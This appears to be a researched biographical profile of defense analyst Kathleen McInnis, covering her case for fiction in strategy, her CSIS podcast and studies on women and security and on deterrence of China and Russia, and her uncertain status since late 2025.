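McInnis later argued that fiction can help war planners as well as the public. She made the case in "Strategists Have Forgotten the Power of Stories", published in *Foreign Policy* on May 19, probably in 2020. The Atlantic Council's *McInnis writes article on strategy and the arts in Foreign Policy* summarizes her argument. She uses the Greek terms *logos* for quantitative reasoning and *mythos* for intuition and creativity, and argues that *logos* alone is not enough for "wicked problems", which are so tangled that people cannot agree on how to define them. Leaders who rely too heavily on *logos* risk failures of imagination. Creative training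 also helps develop *coup d'oeil*, a commander's ability to grasp a situation at a glance.

One of her examples was the Trojan War. In a passage quoted by the audio service Curio, she wrote that the war's lasting influence shows that "creative methodologies" are essential to national security, and that governments would need all their tools during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to her WGBH biography, she had already contributed to *Strategy Strikes Back*, a 2018 collection that used *Star Wars* to explain modern conflict.

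It is hard to show that stories give planners the imagination they need. Historical examples can show that leaders failed to foresee something, but not that reading more literature would have helped them. McInnis's own novel also suggests a different problem. Reilly has plenty of ideas, and Wong stresses that the staff around her do not lack creativity or expertise. The approval process makes their ideas bland. If that is how the Pentagon works, teaching its planners to think more creatively will achieve little unless their superiors let unusual ideas through. Stories may be more useful for showing officials the effects of their own procedures, which is roughly what Wong hoped this novel would do.

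McInnis also taught these ideas. In April 2022, CSIS said that she was teaching courses on creativity and statecraft at the Maxwell School, Syracuse University's school of public affairs. It is unclear how long she did so. In spring 2024, the school's Washington program offered a similar course, "Foresight, Insight, and the Fiction of National Security", in which students read fiction to practice empathy with opponents and to look for dangers they might otherwise miss. But Syracuse University's *EMIR in DC/Maxwell-in-Washington Current Course Offerings (AY 23-24)* lists Tammy Schultz as the teacher. Neither that document nor the program's *Fall 2025 Global Security and Development Program Courses (Maxwell-in-Washington)* lists McInnis as an instructor, though she may have taught in other terms or elsewhere in the school.

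## What did McInnis do at CSIS, and how far did she work on technology and future warfare?

McInnis returned to CSIS in April 2022 and took over Smart Women, Smart Power. CSIS had launched the initiative in December 2014 as a platform for discussing how women influence security, foreign policy and business, according to CSIS's *Smart Women, Smart Power*. In the announcement of her return, McInnis said she wanted to improve understanding of how gender and national security intersect and to develop solutions to transatlantic and global strategic problems, but she didn't mention technology. A biography from her years as director, in E-International Relations' *Thinking Global Podcast*, lists her research areas as gender and national security, global security strategy, defense policy and transatlantic security.

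She also hosted the initiative's podcast. CSIS's *SWSP Podcast Transcripts* lists guests such as Anita Anand, then Canada's defense minister, in April 2022, and Julianne Smith, the US ambassador to NATO, that December. In November 2023 she interviewed Natalia Gavrilița, a former prime minister of Moldova.

### What women add to foreign policy decisions

The podcast supplied the evidence for her first major publication as director, *What Difference Does It Make?*, released on October 15, 2024. McInnis and Alexis Day, the initiative's associate director, asked whether including more women improves decisions in international affairs. They saw two obstacles to an answer, the restrictive cultural norms of security organizations and the lack of objective measures of a successful decision.

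They therefore used a qualitative method, drawing on 54 podcast conversations recorded between April 2022 and December 2023 with "leading women and one man". They concluded that the conversations illustrate powerful contributions by women in some of the world's most influential institutions.

Interviews like these can suggest how women contribute, but they can't show that decisions turned out better with women involved. A former official can explain what she noticed in a meeting that others missed, which no dataset would record. But the guests had reached senior posts and were describing their own careers, and the study had no comparison group of similar decisions that men had made without women.

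Three arms companies, Thales, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems, paid for the report. Shelly O'Neill Stoneman, one of the podcast guests in the study period whose accounts the project collected, was a senior vice president at BAE Systems when she appeared in July 2022. This overlap between sponsors and guests is small, and her subject was the military's former "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" policy on gay service members.

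### Gender as a tool of deterrence

A month later, on November 14, 2024, McInnis published a more ambitious CSIS study, *Countering China and Russia*, with Day, Audrey Aldisert and Benjamin Jensen, the director of the CSIS Futures Lab. The study concerns Women, Peace, and Security, a policy agenda on women's role in preventing and resolving conflict that began with a UN Security Council resolution in 2000. McInnis and her coauthors argue that the US Defense Department should use the agenda's programs to help deter China and Russia.

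Deterrence works only if an adversary believes an action isn't worth taking, so the United States has to understand how the adversary's leaders think about power. McInnis and her colleagues argue that leaders in Beijing and Moscow base part of their power on ideas about men and women. Both governments push women toward marriage and motherhood, treat Western ideas about sexuality as a threat and publicly worry that young men have grown weak. A government that relies on such ideas is vulnerable when people reject them. In China, the Communist Party's earlier campaigns against dissent focused on men, and its efforts to shut down feminist networks only partly succeeded. Women were later at the forefront of the protests against its Covid-19 restrictions.

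The brief lists several ways to exploit this. Talks on women and security let American officials meet partners such as Japan without China present. Harassment of women in politics can be an early warning that a country is drifting toward Moscow or Beijing, as the authors think is happening in Georgia. In their boldest proposal, European allies would be able to call on their entire populations, women included, to resist a Russian attack. NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset Soviet manpower during the Cold War, but the United States is unlikely to want to use them now.

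The team spent a year convening six working groups, conducting dozens of interviews and visiting the American military commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Interviewers asked people about the main problems in their daily work without mentioning gender, and the researchers decided afterward where considering gender might help. This kept the interviewers from prompting the answers they wanted, but it also means the researchers often made the link to gender themselves.

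They then tested their ideas in a tabletop exercise where players devised military activities for competing with China and Russia. Some rounds used activities linked to gender and others didn't, so the team could compare the choices. Preparing partner countries was the most common long-term strategy in both, making up 48 percent of choices in the gender-linked rounds and 45 percent in the others. Players also concentrated on the Indo-Pacific in both, at 75 and 67 percent respectively.

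These results give the brief's main claim little support. The brief first says players thought gender-linked activities brought greater advantages in long-term competition, and quotes one who compared a society that mobilizes everyone with one that mobilizes 49 percent. It then reports no major difference in how players judged long-term effects. The brief doesn't reconcile the two findings or give the number of players. In a group of about 30, a gap of three percentage points would be one person.

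The only meaningful difference the authors identify is that players with gender-linked activities chose intelligence operations less often. The authors think this was probably because players felt that working with civil society groups already told them what was happening. That is plausible, but it shows what players expected from such groups, and a game can't show whether the groups would supply the information.

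Players saw no difference in the risk of escalation either. In discussion they concluded that China would treat almost any new American activity as hostile, so planners might as well assume escalation. If so, the equal scores are weak evidence that gender-linked activities are safe, because the players expected escalation whatever they did.

One of the two objections the brief considers is that American support could expose women to retaliation, since authoritarian governments often target women's groups, and conspiracy theories about US backing spread when women gain status. The authors reply that officials should proceed carefully and aim to do no harm. Yet they also suggest working with women's groups in countries like Papua New Guinea to gather information on Chinese economic coercion and infrastructure projects. A group that did this would find it harder to deny working for Washington,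 and the general advice to be careful doesn't address that problem.

The other objection is that the Pentagon would be "weaponizing" an agenda meant for peace. McInnis and her colleagues answer that women already take part in wars and sometimes decide their outcome, and that a strategy that includes women is more likely to prevent a war. This answer is strongest for Ukraine, where the team heard in interviews in August 2023 that investment in civil society since 2014, especially in women's groups, had helped create the national will to fight. The answer is weaker for proposals meant mainly to give the United States an advantage, such as using women in US units abroad to undermine an adversary's morale.

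The study recommended creating a pilot fund for the work and giving the Pentagon's gender advisers a larger part in war planning. The Office of the Secretary of Defense had paid for the study. According to the feed of her CSIS podcast, *Smart Women, Smart Power*, McInnis discussed the study there six days after its release with Kyleanne Hunter, who ran RAND's work on Women, Peace, and Security, and Monica Herrera, a senior gender adviser at the Pentagon. Both guests knew the subject well, but they also worked in the field whose value the study was meant to establish.

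### NATO, Washington politics and a visa loophole

The November brief had described the agenda as one that democracies often consider uncontroversial. Three months later, McInnis defended it in *Why the Women, Peace, and Security Act Strengthens U.S. Defense Strategy*, which CSIS's *Gender and International Security* lists with the date February 11, 2025. She argued that the Pentagon's programs under the act, a law from Trump's first term, already fitted the Trump administration's policy.

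She also kept writing about NATO. In a summer 2024 article for the national security site Lawfare, she argued that President Trump could not withdraw from the alliance but could "quiet quit" by ceasing to take part. The argument applies an idea from her book on coalitions, partial defection, to the alliance's leading member.

In March 2025 she wrote about the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory in the western Pacific. CSIS's *Sealing the Interagency Cracks* describes how Chinese nationals used an immigration loophole to fly to Saipan and then took gang-operated boats to Guam, where some engaged in "suspicious activities" near American bases. She treated this as a problem of coordination between government agencies, much as she had treated the campaign against the Islamic State when she worked at the Congressional Research Service. McInnis shared the piece on Bluesky on March 13 and remarked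 that people had called her a national security "Swiss army knife".

### Technology on the podcast

McInnis's clearest contact with the AI industry was an interview with Ashley Pilipiszyn, who in 2018 had to choose between concentrating on her PhD and becoming an early employee of OpenAI, then a nonprofit with an uncertain future. McInnis and her co-host, Lauren Bedula, spoke with Pilipiszyn in CSIS's *To Infinity and Beyond*, an episode released on December 19, 2024, which also covered the space race between the United States and China. Bedula was a nonresident associate of CSIS's program on intelligence, national security and technology, and so had a closer connection to the subject than McInnis did.

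CSIS presented the episode as the story of a career decision, and its description attributes no opinion on AI to either host. Another episode, *Inside Modern Defense Tech*, released on June 11, 2025, featured Erin Biggers, vice president of mission at Vannevar Labs, a company that makes defense software. Biggers served in the Air Force before helping the company grow. CSIS says Vannevar has a "bold mission" to bring the best American technology to public servants, but it wrote this to introduce a guest, and it should not be read as McInnis's assessment of the firm or its products.

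The podcast had covered technology well before the OpenAI episode. In May 2023 McInnis interviewed Shannon Clark of the data company Palantir about technology for Navy SEALs' mental resilience. That September she did an episode on digital privacy and another on semiconductors with Kathleen Kingscott of IBM Research. In CSIS's *The Murky World of Deepfakes* (May 15, 2024), Di Cooke discussed her study of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) and which countermeasures deserved priority.

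Two more episodes in 2025 dealt with digital threats. In January, Pavlina Pavlova, a cybercrime expert at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, described how data breaches and cyberattacks affect women and men differently, especially in health care. In August, Jennifer Ewbank recalled leading the CIA's digital innovation team and making China's national digital strategy its central concern. McInnis chose the subjects, or at least asked about them, but her guests had done the research or run the programs.

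The initiative also published *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a brief on AI dated November 1, 2024, whose six authors include Cooke and Day but not McInnis. She is also not a contributor to *War and the Modern Battlefield*, a CSIS report from September 2025. Both publications are part of CSIS's work on technology and war, but neither is evidence of her views.

### Her own statements on future war

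McInnis has made few statements about future warfare, and most concern how strategists think. No known article or speech sets out her position on military AI, autonomous weapons or drones. She may have given her opinions on them in one of her many podcast conversations.

McInnis's earliest relevant statement dates from July 7, 2015, when she joined a panel called "How to Write and Fight World War III" in the Atlantic Council's Art of Future Warfare series. The occasion was *Ghost Fleet*, a new novel by Peter W. Singer and August Cole about a future great war. Singer and Cole were also on the panel. The Atlantic Council quotes McInnis as calling literature and art "natural intellectual playgrounds of statesmen". She thought fiction could help governments out of a "circular thought rut", and she made a similar case for imagination in her *Foreign Policy* article on stories and strategy. The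 warning about cyberattacks on life-support systems came from another panelist, the naval officer Mark Seip.

In 2021 she contributed a chapter to *To Boldly Go*, a collection of essays that used science fiction to discuss leadership and war, co-edited by Steven Leonard, who had praised her novel. The contents list in Janeen Webb's *To Boldly Go* lists McInnis's chapter as "Sun Tzu, Ender, and the Old Man". The collection covers artificial intelligence in a separate chapter by Rita Konaev, who used *Terminator* and *Star Wars* to examine how people and machines work together.

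McInnis wrote about strategic empathy, the ability to see a situation as an adversary or ally sees it. One of her examples was *Ender's Game*, Orson Scott Card's novel about a boy whom the military trains to fight an alien species. In *What We Can Learn from a Galaxy Far Far Away*, an October 2021 review in Diplomatic Courier, Joshua Huminski summarizes her as arguing that analysts often have enough information but fail to look at it from the other side's perspective. If so, better sensors or faster data processing would not fully solve the problem, though this inference goes beyond Huminski's summary.

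The 2024 brief on China and Russia comes closer to a general view of technology. McInnis and her co-authors call deterrence "a psychological calculation rather than a particular widget or program". They still consider military capabilities essential, because an adversary has to believe that the United States both can and will act. But they see understanding hostile governments as the Pentagon's main difficulty, and they propose a more fully mobilized society to counter Russia's larger supply of soldiers. They don't discuss an obvious alternative, using drones or other autonomous systems to make up the numbers. The brief has four authors, so it's unclear how much of this emphasis was McInnis's, but it fits her earlier chapter.

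She returned to mobilization on April 17, 2025, in a CSIS discussion of lessons from Russia's war about how to prepare a whole society for conflict. Her guests were Iryna Nykorak, a member of Ukraine's parliament, and Scott Murphy, a US Marine Corps officer.

McInnis's Bluesky posts from February to June 2025 were mainly about Ukraine, NATO and the turmoil in Washington, and none was about military AI or drones. She came closest to weapons technology on March 6, when she responded to a suggestion that Finland cancel its order for American F-35 fighters in case Washington cut off support. She wrote that American arms sales abroad indirectly show how far other countries support US leadership, and did not discuss the aircraft's capabilities.

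### Her position since October 2025

McInnis gave up the directorship in 2025, probably between late August and late October. She was still hosting the podcast on August 27, when the Ewbank episode appeared. On October 24, she was the guest, and media executive Nina Easton interviewed her about leading the initiative and the research agenda she had shaped. A week later, Emily Harding, the vice president in charge of CSIS's Defense and Security Department, was guest host. Harding also hosted the next episode, on January 9, 2026, in which the British interviewer Mishal Husain discussed artificial intelligence and changes in global leadership, according to CSIS's *Smart Women, Smart Power Podcast*.

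It is less certain whether McInnis is still a senior fellow. CSIS describes her on its page for the October interview as "Former Director, Smart Women, Smart Power Initiative and Senior Fellow, Defense and Security Department", where "former" could apply to the first post alone or to both. CSIS still used the same wording on a page for the deepfakes episode in July 2026. The label isn't strong evidence of her current status, because institutions are often slow to update such pages. Her Lawfare author page, for instance, still lists her as the initiative's director.

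CSIS has not clearly said in public that she left, and there is no confirmed record of a later job. Its podcast list has no episode by her after the October interview. She may have stayed on as a senior fellow with little public output, or moved to a post she hasn't announced. As of December 2026, she is most safely described as the former director of Smart Women, Smart Power, with her status as a senior fellow unconfirmed.
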